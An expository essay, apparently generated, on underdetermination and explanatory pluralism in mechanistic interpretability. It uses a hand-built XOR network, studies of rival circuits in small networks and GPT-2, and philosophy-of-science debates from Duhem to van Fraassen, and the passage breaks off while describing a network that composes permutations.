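# Underdetermination and explanatory pluralism in mechanistic interpretability

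## What a mechanistic explanation says about a network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers look for the algorithm the network runs and the parts of the network that run it. Training produces these inner workings without an engineer writing them, so the job is closer to biology than to reading somebody else's code. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend that researchers study a complex AI system as they would an organism, by finding out which components do what and how they work together.

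The field has tests for whether an explanation fits a network, but more than one explanation can pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched through the candidate explanations of some very small networks and found many that contradict one another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports alternative circuits in pre-trained language models, more commonly when a model's confidence in its answer is low. Perhaps only one explanation is true and the tests are too weak to pick it out, or perhaps several are acceptable, each for some purpose. To judge between these views, it helps to know exactly what an explanation claims, and a network small enough to check on paper can illustrate most of this.

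### A network that computes XOR

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Each of its units, or neurons, holds a number called its activation. A unit computes its activation by multiplying the activations of earlier units by fixed numbers called weights, adding up the results and a constant, and applying a simple function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. During training, an automatic procedure compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error.

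XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden units (units that sit between input and output) can compute it:

- h1 = ReLU(a + b)
- h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- output = h1 − 2 × h2

With both inputs at 0, h1, h2 and the output are all 0. With one input on, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output is 1. With both on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. These weights are hand-picked, not trained, which keeps the sums easy. Any output above one half counts as "true".

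So what algorithm is this? There is more than one recipe for XOR. The formula (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and gives true when at least one is on but not both. The formula (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a) checks whether only a is on and whether only b is on, and gives true when either check succeeds. Call them the OR/AND algorithm and the only-a/only-b algorithm. Their answers agree on every input, but their intermediate values don't:

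| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | only a | only b | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OR/AND algorithm has the same intermediate values, 1 and 0, for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so those values do not show which input was on. The only-a/only-b algorithm does distinguish these two inputs, but it has the same intermediate values, 0 and 0, for (0, 0) and (1, 1). An investigator can therefore check which inputs give the same hidden values. In the network above, h1 and h2 are 1 and 0 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so "only a" cannot be determined from them, and the network cannot be running the only-a/only-b algorithm.

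A different network has hidden units g1 = ReLU(a − b) and g2 = ReLU(b − a), with g1 + g2 as its output. It also computes XOR, but its hidden units directly represent "only a" and "only b", the reverse of the previous network. OR and AND cannot be recovered from them, because both units are 0 for (0, 0) and for (1, 1). Observing only the inputs and outputs of the two networks would not reveal this difference.

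### The what and the where

Méloux and colleagues split a mechanistic explanation into the "what", an algorithm, and the "where", the place in the network where that algorithm happens. For the h1/h2 network, the "what" is the OR/AND algorithm, and the "where" is OR at h1 and AND at h2. Most of the field's vocabulary is used to specify one of these parts precisely.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is supposed to produce some behaviour. If the XOR network had a third hidden unit with a weight of zero to the output, the circuit for XOR would be everything except that unit. Méloux and colleagues test a proposed circuit by running it without the rest of the network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree.

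Researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's content (what it is about) and its vehicle (the internal thing that carries the content). "At least one input is on" is a feature in the sense of content, and the unit h1 is a feature in the sense of vehicle. A vehicle can also be a weighted combination of units, which interpretability researchers call a direction in the network's activation space. For example, h1 − h2 is 0, 1, 1, 1 down the rows of the table, which matches the OR column.

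To connect an algorithm to a network, a researcher needs an alignment map, a rule that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. For the XOR network, a simple map is enough, in which h1 and h2 each count as false when they are 0 and true otherwise. Alignment maps can also mix the units before translating them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines the general version as a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new quantities, with each of the algorithm's variables assigned its own subset of them. For example, a map can replace (h1, h2) with (h1 − h2, h2), so that the difference represents OR and h2 represents AND. Most researchers limit themselves to linear maps like this one, which only scale and add.

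A map could still fit the activations by coincidence, since a unit may correlate with OR without the output depending on it in the right way. The standard check is the interchange intervention. The researcher picks a base input and a source input, runs the network on the source, and records the activations of the chosen part. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replacing that part's activations with the recorded ones. Finally, the researcher makes the same swap on the matching variable in the algorithm and checks whether its output agrees with the network's.

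If the base is (1, 0), the source is (1, 1), and we swap in h2 from the source, the network has h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, so it outputs −1, which counts as false. The algorithm also answers false, because OR stays true and AND becomes true. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests on which the network and the algorithm agree. Four possible bases and four possible sources give 16 swaps for each of the XOR network's two hidden units, and all 32 agree, so the IIA is 1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the base and the source are the same input.

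Swaps can also distinguish networks that behave identically. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, no swap changes the answer in the OR/AND algorithm, because OR and AND each have the same value on both inputs. Likewise, swapping h1 or h2 in the network leaves the output at 1. In the only-a/only-b algorithm, replacing "only a" with its source value changes the answer from true to false, and swapping g1 in the other network changes the output from 1 to 0.

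Trained networks differ in similar ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd (in effect, repeated XOR). All 30 were right every time. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the running answer, counting a group only if swapping its activations worked more than 90% of the time. The group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

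The swaps are evidence of causal abstraction. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network, under a given alignment map, if changing a variable of the model and changing the matching part of the network always have matching effects. This relation is all-or-nothing, but IIA measures how close a network comes to it. Geiger and colleagues illustrate causal abstraction with a network that sees two pairs of shapes and must output true if both pairs match or neither does. They set the weights by hand so that one group of four hidden units represents whether the first pair matches and another group represents whether the second does. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them. When the same network learns the task from examples, its weights look like noise,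 and researchers have to search for a rotation of the hidden layer that reveals the algorithm.

### When two explanations disagree

Two explanations can differ and still be compatible. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible when they have the same target and the same kind of simplification but involve different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

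The XOR network already contains a mild case of the second sort. One explanation puts OR at h1, and another puts it at the difference h1 − h2. These claims differ because they call for different interventions. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping h1 sets it to 1 and gives an output of −1, while swapping the difference and holding h2 fixed sets h1 to 2 and gives an output of 0. Both outputs count as false, as the algorithm requires, and both explanations pass every possible swap. A reader could reasonably dismiss the difference as bookkeeping, so any definition of identifiability (the property that exactly one explanation passes) has to allow for differences that everyone agrees are harmless. Méloux and colleagues, for instance, do not count an explanation as new if it only relabels 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, but they do count a change of location.

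When several explanations of a network survive testing, the problem could be any of three, and each calls for a different response.

The most familiar is underdetermination, in which one of the explanations is true but the evidence does not settle which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it leaves open one orange with eight apples, two oranges with six apples, and so on. Only one combination is in the bag, and looking inside would reveal it. Someone who has only the truth table of an XOR network is in the same position, and looking inside the network would show whether it has the h1/h2 or the g1/g2 design. Sometimes later evidence could settle the question and sometimes no possible evidence could, but one answer is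 right either way.

With indeterminacy, by contrast, no fact makes one of the rivals true and the others false. Two hikers arguing about the exact metre at which a hill stops and the valley begins could survey every stone with perfect instruments and still have no answer. Whether OR "really" sits at h1 or at h1 − h2 looks like a similar question, since we know every weight and the swaps favour neither. Sutter and colleagues generalise the worry by proving that if alignment maps can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. One of their assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. The h1/h2 network violates it, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations, but that depends on exactly equal weights, which training will hardly ever produce.

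When several explanations of a network fit the evidence, it is hard to tell whether the evidence is incomplete (underdetermination) or there is no fact about which explanation is correct (indeterminacy). A researcher with full access can read every weight and run any intervention, so it isn't obvious what further evidence could decide between the explanations. Some hold that better tests would provide it. Others suspect that researchers already have access to all the relevant evidence.

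Compatible plurality is the harmless case, in which several explanations are true because they answer different questions. If a loaf comes out flat, a baker may blame old yeast and a chemist may say that too little carbon dioxide formed in the dough, and both can be right. Likewise, one person may explain the XOR network's output of 0 on (1, 1) by the weight of −2 on h2, and another by the fact that the network checks for "both on". They describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Such explanations don't count as incompatible, because the definition requires incompatible explanations to share a target and a kind of simplification. Explanatory pluralism, the view that several explanations of one system can all be legitimate, is easy to accept here but much more controversial for incompatible explanations.

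Realists think a good explanation describes an algorithm or features that the network has regardless of anyone's purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Pragmatists judge an explanation by what it lets people predict, change or decide, and Williams and colleagues would judge ways of dividing up a network by that kind of usefulness rather than by how well they match a unique "real" structure. So when two incompatible explanations pass every test, a realist will still ask which is true, while a pragmatist may be content to use both.

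## Counting the explanations that fit one small network

Interpretability researchers usually stop searching once they find an explanation that passes their tests, so they don't learn how many others would also have passed. Méloux and colleagues studied this question in networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. They trained multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, on Boolean functions such as XOR. Then they listed each network's candidate explanations and counted those with a perfect score.

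### Two ways to search

In the strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", a researcher first looks for a circuit that does the network's job on its own, then works out which algorithm the circuit runs. In the exhaustive version, a circuit passes if its circuit error is zero. An interpretation of the circuit gives each unit a rule for reading its activation as true or false. It passes if each unit's readings match the output of some logic gate applied to the readings of the units that feed it.

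A small change to the hand-built XOR network shows how both steps can yield several answers. If we add a third hidden unit, h3, that is an exact copy of h1, and make the output h1 + h3 − 4 × h2, the outputs down the rows of the truth table are 0, 2, 2 and 0, so the network still computes XOR. Removing either h1 or h3 changes the outputs to 0, 1, 1 and −2, which are still right. The full network and these two smaller versions are therefore all perfect circuits, and cutting single connections gives more. For example, if we cut the connection from input a to h1, the answers stay correct, but h1 now indicates only whether b is on.

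The full circuit also has several interpretations. The activations of h1 are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so h1 computes OR if anything above 0.5 counts as true, and AND if only values above 1.5 do. The same is true of h3. Reading both as AND is the only combination that fails, because it gives (0, 0) and (0, 1) the same internal values even though their answers differ. The three remaining interpretations differ in which units compute OR. In a trained network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) will rarely produce exactly the same activation, so there is usually one more possible threshold, and extra layers multiply the options.

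"What-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and searches for groups of units that carry its variables. A mapping of variables to units passes if its IIA is 1. Méloux and colleagues count only minimal mappings, which fail if any unit is removed, so adding idle units doesn't increase the total. In the three-unit network, OR must be mapped to h1 and h3 together. Suppose we map it to h1 alone, take (0, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, and replace h1's value on the base with its value on the source. The algorithm's answer changes to false, but h3 keeps the network's output at 1.

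### What the counts came to

For a single small XOR network, where-then-what produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 complete explanations. What-then-where produced 159 perfect minimal mappings from only two candidate algorithms. Neither method gave a unique explanation at any stage. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, more than one algorithm fitted the network, and a single algorithm could be mapped to different parts of it.

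Explanations on the list that use different gates, or put the same gate in different places, are incompatible in the sense defined earlier. They all concern the same behaviour of the same network and simplify the network in the same way, by treating activations as two-valued variables connected by logic gates.

The conflicts between these explanations may not all deserve equal weight. The unit h3 in the example holds a count of how many inputs are on, and both OR and AND can be recovered from a count. Logic gates describe a counting unit only coarsely, so some of the 535.8 interpretations may be different approximations of the same quantity. But this doesn't reconcile the 85 circuits, which disagree about which parts of the network perform the computation.

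When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Some of the growth occurs because wider networks have more possible circuits. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output has 10 connections if its layers are two units wide and 40 if they are five wide. The number of possible sets of connections therefore goes from about a thousand to about a trillion, and a test that rejected all but one in a million would still leave about a million. A researcher who finds one perfect circuit in a wide network has thus learned little about whether it is the only one, but the growth doesn't show that the test becomes more lenient in bigger networks.

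Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of competing explanations but did not eliminate them. Méloux and colleagues also tested a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up that also trained small perceptrons on Boolean tasks, looked for the conditions that produce equivalent circuits. It reports that wider hidden layers again led to many more of them. Training methods that push a network towards sparse connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness, although sparsity might be expected to leave less room for alternatives. Task difficulty mattered a lot. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits around it. This gives some support to the view that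 XOR is too easy to be representative, because a harder task may use more of a network's capacity and leave less room for redundant circuits.

### Would stricter tests leave one explanation?

One objection to the 85 circuits is that circuit error ignores what the left-out parts do. In the three-unit network, h1 and h2 make a perfect circuit when we delete h3. But if we run the whole network on (0, 0) and set h3 to 1, the value it takes on (0, 1), the output becomes 1, which is wrong. Circuit error can't detect this effect because the test deletes h3. IIA has weaknesses too, since it can be high even for networks with random weights if the alignment map is flexible enough.

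A 2026 series of blog posts, "Which Circuit is it?", tested whether stricter standards would help. Its network learned XOR with two hidden layers of two units each, and again several circuits were perfect, many of which did not contain one another. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* compares them using only inputs and outputs. Adding noise to the inputs did not separate the two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44, and neither did unfamiliar inputs such as (0, 10), for which the right answer is still "true". When the network had been trained without noise, the scores differed more, but one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another on unfamiliar ones.

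In an example constructed by He and colleagues, a recurrent network of four noisy units and a chain in which information only flows forward provably have identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay, so no amount of that data could tell them apart. Recording one internal unit was enough to distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units took about four trials. But these are two different systems, like the two hand-built XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues studied one network, and rival explanations still fit it even though every weight and activation was available.

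The later posts in the series examine the network's internals. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, changing the activations of units that a circuit shares with the full network gave circuit 34 a narrow lead over circuit 44. Extreme changes to units outside the circuits broke every candidate. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* adds tests that swap values between runs on two inputs, both in the circuit and in everything around it. Two of these tests address the complaint about left-out parts by measuring whether those parts can restore the right answer by themselves and whether disturbing them spoils it. Circuit 34 scored highest on both, while tests of the circuit alone left several candidates tied. But circuit 34 specifies only which units to include. There were several ways to choose the connections between those units, some of which were not subsets of one another, and they all scored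 the same.

Stricter tests do remove rival explanations, which supports the people who blame the tests, but some rivals remained even in a network with four hidden units. Méloux and colleagues leave open both adopting tighter criteria and no longer expecting a unique explanation where prediction and control are enough.

The Boolean setting also limits the result. The candidates use only two-valued variables, and a richer vocabulary could only add explanations that pass the same tests, so in that sense the counts are low. But XOR has only four possible inputs, while a language model has to handle an enormous variety of text with the same weights, which could in principle constrain its inner workings far more tightly.

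### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers search for alternative circuits without trying to find them all. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed a standard search method to penalise overlap with circuits it had already found. Their main task was indirect object identification, in which a model reads something like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and must continue with "Mary". In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they found two circuits that each got every example right with the rest of the model switched off. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96.

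The search also required completeness, meaning that the rest of the network should fail at the task once the circuit is removed. The rest scored about 46% in both cases, no better than guessing. But the two circuits barely overlap, so almost all of the second circuit is still present when the network fails without the first. A set of connections can evidently contain most of a working circuit and still fail, because other connections interfere. Passing the completeness test, which seems to be the stricter test that critics want, therefore doesn't show that the first circuit is the only place where the model could do the task.

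Chen and colleagues think their result differs in kind from that of Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits they see as evidence about how small networks pack several functions into the same units. A realist could also draw support from Chen and colleagues' finding that twenty circuits for the task shared 11 connections, which alone scored above 90%. Just three connections scored 86.7%. They reply that these three are not essential, since the search finds good circuits without them if it treats the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. Those circuits are rival explanations only if the target is still the same, and it arguably isn't.

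Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that such rivals are often the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task of copying a sequence, and varied only how common the words in the input were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words. But connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare-word and common-word inputs also worked. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and the tests distinguished them. If this is right, counting circuits overstates the number of explanations, and researchers should compare whole families of circuits instead.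 *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes this approach, defining two interpretations as equivalent if and only if the sets of circuits that implement them are equivalent.

Mahale (2026) found the opposite in *Explanation Multiplicity*, running circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, each taken from published software. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 41% placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and 28%, the next largest group, placed it in the late layers. Across prompts, the circuits' behaviour was essentially uncorrelated, so they weren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism. With the measure of success held fixed, 59.4% of pairs still conflicted, which fell to 27% when circuit size was left out of the comparison. Makou and colleagues kept their method the same and varied the inputs,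 while Mahale varied the method, so they could both be right. Different methods may sample from different families of circuits.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* took groups of 12 neurons that could change a model's answer to a two-step question and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. This doesn't show that the original answer has two explanations, because both subsets could belong to a single mechanism that produced it.

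In some cases, only one candidate circuit passes. He et al. also tested all pairs among the 144 attention heads (components that move information between words) in five GPT-2-sized models that differed only in their random starting point. With a pass mark of 90% on interchange interventions for indirect object identification, exactly one pair passed in each model. In the original GPT-2 small, no pair passed and three heads were needed. At a pass mark of 95%, some of the five models needed three heads as well, so the size of the smallest circuit depends on the pass mark the researcher picks.

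## Underdetermination of theory by evidence, applied to networks

A pass mark is only one of the assumptions needed to test an explanation. Philosophers of science have long argued about how much such assumptions weaken evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two problems that are often both called underdetermination. In the holist kind, a prediction fails and the evidence does not show which assumption to give up. In the contrastive kind, more than one theory fits the evidence.

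### When a test fails

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science who worked around 1900, pointed out that no hypothesis yields a prediction by itself. Physicists have to add assumptions about their instruments and about everything else that affects the result. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and an experiment by Léon Foucault showed the reverse. Duhem argued that this showed only that there was an error somewhere in the particle theory or the assumptions physicists had added to it. It is often unclear in advance which part to blame. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and so found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the anomaly remained until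 Einstein's theory of gravity explained it.

A failed interchange test leaves a researcher in the same position. Suppose they test the OR/AND explanation of the h1/h2 network on imprecise inputs, with 0.8 sometimes standing in for 1. On (0.8, 0.8), h1 is 1.6 and h2 is 0.6, so the output is 0.4, which correctly counts as false. If they then run the base input (1, 1) but replace h2 with its value from the source input (0.8, 0.8), h1 is 2 and h2 is 0.6, so the network outputs 0.8, which counts as true. In the algorithm, OR and AND are both true, so the answer should be false.

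The algorithm may be wrong. If h1 holds the total of the inputs and h2 holds the amount by which the total exceeds 1, the network is doing arithmetic on quantities and should output 0.8. Or the algorithm may be right and the alignment map wrong. If OR is located at h1 − h2, swapping h2 while holding that difference at 1 gives h1 = 1.6 and an output of 0.4, so the test passes. A third possibility is that 0.8 was never a legitimate input. Finally, the metric may be at fault, since the four ordinary inputs don't require the cut-off for "true" to be one half. With a cut-off of 0.9, the output of 0.8 counts as false and the disagreement disappears.

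The metric can mislead just as much in the other direction. Suppose we require the network's output on the 32 ordinary swaps to be within one half of the algorithm's exact 0 or 1, rather than only on the right side of one half. Then 12 of the swaps fail, and the IIA falls from 1 to 0.625, although the network, the algorithm and the map are unchanged.

W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He described our beliefs as a connected web that touches experience only at its edges, and held that we can keep any belief if we change enough of the others. Someone who sees no brick houses on Elm Street can conclude that there are none, or that they are on a different street. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that this shows only which responses are possible, and that many of them would be unreasonable. The XOR example supports him. Moving the cut-off to 0.9 makes the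 algorithm fit this swap, but then the network gives the wrong answer on (0.8, 0), where its output is also 0.8. Dropping the imprecise inputs is sensible if the network will only receive 0s and 1s, but evasive if its designers trained it on noisy inputs. Quine's defenders can answer that our standards of reasonableness are also part of the web. Interpretability researchers sometimes revise theirs, for example when they argue over whether an alignment map has to be linear.

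Larger networks bring in more assumptions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, start from the principle that every conclusion about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it. They note that the results of activation patching, the general technique of overwriting activations to see what changes, can vary with the metric and with how the researcher corrupts the input. Researchers also commonly assume that intervening on one part of a system leaves the rest as it was. When they disable attention heads in a language model, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, by an amount that differs from input to input. Similarly, briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its singing at once, but after permanent damage to that region the song recovers. Either result alone would give an experimenter a misleading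 idea of what the region does.

Passing a test also depends on assumptions. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample of inputs. They also note that the measure relies on the assumption that different variables of the algorithm occupy separate parts of the network, which may be false of real models.

### When several theories fit

Duhem also saw that refuting one theory does not prove its competitor. In geometry, if one of two contradictory statements is false, the other must be true. But showing that light is not a stream of particles does not prove that it is a wave in some medium, because it might be neither. A common illustration of underdetermination is that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many of these curves but leaves infinitely many others.

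In the best-known scientific example, from Bas van Fraassen, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. The theory therefore has infinitely many versions, one for each velocity, and no observation could favour any of them. Philosophers call such theories empirically equivalent, and the choice between them is permanently underdetermined. Underdetermination is transient if the theories are tied only on the evidence available now.

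Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made two replies. The first is that empirical equivalence depends on the state of science. New instruments change what people can observe, and new background knowledge changes what a theory predicts, so two theories that are equivalent today may not be equivalent later. In the XOR network, for example, the explanation that places OR at h1 and the one that places it at h1 − h2 both passed every swap on ordinary inputs. If each input may be 0, 0.8 or 1, there are nine input pairs and 162 swaps. The explanation with OR at h1 − h2 passes them all, while the one with OR at h1 fails six. The two explanations were therefore only temporarily equivalent, at least for someone who accepts 0.8 as a fair input.

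Hu and colleagues recommend deliberately looking for such tie-breakers by working out where competing accounts of a component predict different results and intervening there. In one of their examples, mice had to wait before making a movement, and activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. Each half might have maintained this activity alone, both might have held copies, or each might have needed the other. After experimenters silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to normal, but after they silenced both, activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Together, these results suggest that the halves are partly redundant and can restore each other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

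Laudan and Leplin's second reply is that theories with identical predictions can still differ in how well the evidence supports them. One might follow from a more general theory that has independent support. This is important for networks because evidence about one network can support an explanation of another.

Other philosophers doubt that there are many real cases. Philip Kitcher thinks we should keep believing a well-supported theory until somebody produces an actual rival, and then consider whether it is a serious one. André Kukla tried to show that rivals always exist by giving recipes for making them. From any theory, for instance, we can form the claim that the world behaves as the theory describes when we are looking and differently when we are not. Kyle Stanford objects that such recipes only repeat the sceptical worry that an evil demon might be deceiving us, which threatens every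 belief equally and is not a special problem for science. He is also unimpressed by van Fraassen's example, because each version of Newton's theory adds a claim about absolute speed for which the theory itself implies there can be no evidence. We can remove that claim and keep the rest.

Stanford worries more about rivals that nobody has thought of yet. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which no one had yet conceived. He argues that this has happened so often in the history of science that our current theories probably have unconceived rivals too. Each tie is transient, but new ones keep arising, and scientists can't see them at the time.

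The strength of these replies changes a lot once someone has listed the rivals. Kitcher asked for a rival, and Méloux and colleagues produced tens of thousands. These rivals also don't come from a Kukla-style recipe, since each assigns particular gates to particular units and passed a test that many candidates failed. Kitcher could still question how serious they are, because some may only be rough versions of others.

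Stanford's advice to remove the extra claims works in some cases. In the three-unit network from the previous section, following it leaves the claim that the network needs h2 and at least one of the other two units, which is a better explanation than either of the smaller circuits. But the two GPT-2 circuits that Chen and colleagues found barely overlap, so keeping just the shared part would discard most of both explanations.

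An exhaustive list also reduces the worry about rivals nobody has thought of, but only for rivals that can be expressed in the list's vocabulary. For networks of the size used in the XOR example, Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR built from AND, OR and negation. Those formulas don't include an algorithm that adds its inputs and subtracts twice the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, though it describes the h1/h2 network perfectly. Laudan and Leplin's replies hold up best, because further tests did eliminate some of the rival XOR circuits, and a list of explanations that all pass one test doesn't show which of them has more support from other evidence.

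### What full access leaves open

Physicists can't look up the laws of nature, so their theories always go beyond what they have observed. But a researcher with full access to a network has its weights and the rules of arithmetic, which determine its output on any input and the effect of any swap, so the evidence leaves nothing underdetermined at this level.

Van Fraassen thought that science needs only theories that are true of what we can observe, and that we can withhold belief about the rest, such as particles too small to see. In a network, hidden activations are as easy to observe as outputs, so there would be much less to withhold belief about. Higher-level descriptions still go beyond the observations, because they claim that certain activations stand for OR or that a certain group of units performs a certain step. Different descriptions can summarise the same arithmetic, and even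 the complete list of weights doesn't specify which one to use.

Some disagreements about networks nonetheless come from ordinary ignorance. Researchers can have full access to a large language model without knowing how it behaves on every input, and Méloux and colleagues cite research suggesting that many questions about a network's inner workings are computationally very hard. People also want to generalise from the networks they have studied to others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that several algorithms can fit a set of training data equally well, that training picks one without showing which, and that the choice decides how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Here the training data underdetermine the network, and reading the weights helps. The problem is different when the network underdetermines its own explanation, because no experiment on a network could separate two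 explanations that agreed about every possible intervention on it.

Méloux and colleagues compare their result to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which they say posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The Lagrangian formulation describes a moving body by its position and velocity, and the Hamiltonian by its position and momentum. For a ball of known mass, anyone can convert one description into the other, since momentum is mass times velocity.

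Philosophers disagree about whether these are two theories. Barrett shows in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics* that the answer depends on what we mean by "equivalent" and on how we define each theory. The two formulations fail a strict standard, on which their mathematical models must have the same structure, but so do two versions of Einstein's theory of gravity that differ only in a choice of plus and minus signs. A more lenient standard, categorical equivalence, requires that we can translate the models of each theory into models of the other and back without losing anything, including the predictions. The two formulations meet this standard on one natural reading but not on another.

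Others think the differences between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are real. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, holds that these differences may make them distinct theories, and had argued earlier that the Hamiltonian formulation has less structure. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, argues that the Lagrangian framework is more natural for classical systems.

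So the comparison supports less than it seems to. If the formulations are equivalent, physicists have one theory in two notations, and nothing is underdetermined. Magnus (2010) calls this the "identical rivals" response and notes that it is disputed, since one argument makes it the right response by default and another makes it never right. If the formulations are different theories, people on both sides think there are reasons to prefer one, even though the predictions are the same.

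The comparison suggests asking whether two explanations of a network can be translated into each other without loss. The pairs (h1, h2) and (h1 − h2, h2) pass, because each pair can be calculated from the other. The OR/AND and only-a/only-b algorithms fail, because OR and AND don't reveal which input was on. Many of the rivals that Méloux and colleagues found differ from the two formulations of mechanics in another way. Physicists expect the formulations to agree on every experiment, while the rival XOR circuits in the later blog posts gave different results when the tests disturbed more of the network. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* argues that theories sharing all their observable consequences must also agree on much of their theory. If so, two explanations of a network that passed every conceivable test would probably have a lot in common, and a further test is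 most likely to separate the rivals with the least in common.

### Three accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Interpretability researchers have already had one such dispute. It began with *A Toy Model of Universality*, in which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine two shuffles of five items into the single shuffle with the same effect. The 120 possible shuffles, together with the rule for combining them, form the group S5. The network takes two shuffles as input, has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

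Their explanation uses representation theory, a branch of mathematics. A representation assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each shuffle, so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. In the simplest useful one, the sign representation, each matrix is a single number, 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of two-item exchanges and −1 if it takes an odd number. Combining an even shuffle with an odd one gives 1 × −1 = −1, which marks an odd shuffle. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices and carries much more information. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network converts its two inputs into such matrices, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer by a sum that is largest when the candidate's matrix matches the product.

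Four lines of evidence supported this interpretation. A mixture of the scores that the sign and standard representations would give accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The input and output weights worked like look-up tables for the same two representations. The matrix products could be extracted from the hidden activations. Removing the parts of the network that the algorithm uses destroyed its performance, while removing the rest did not reduce it.

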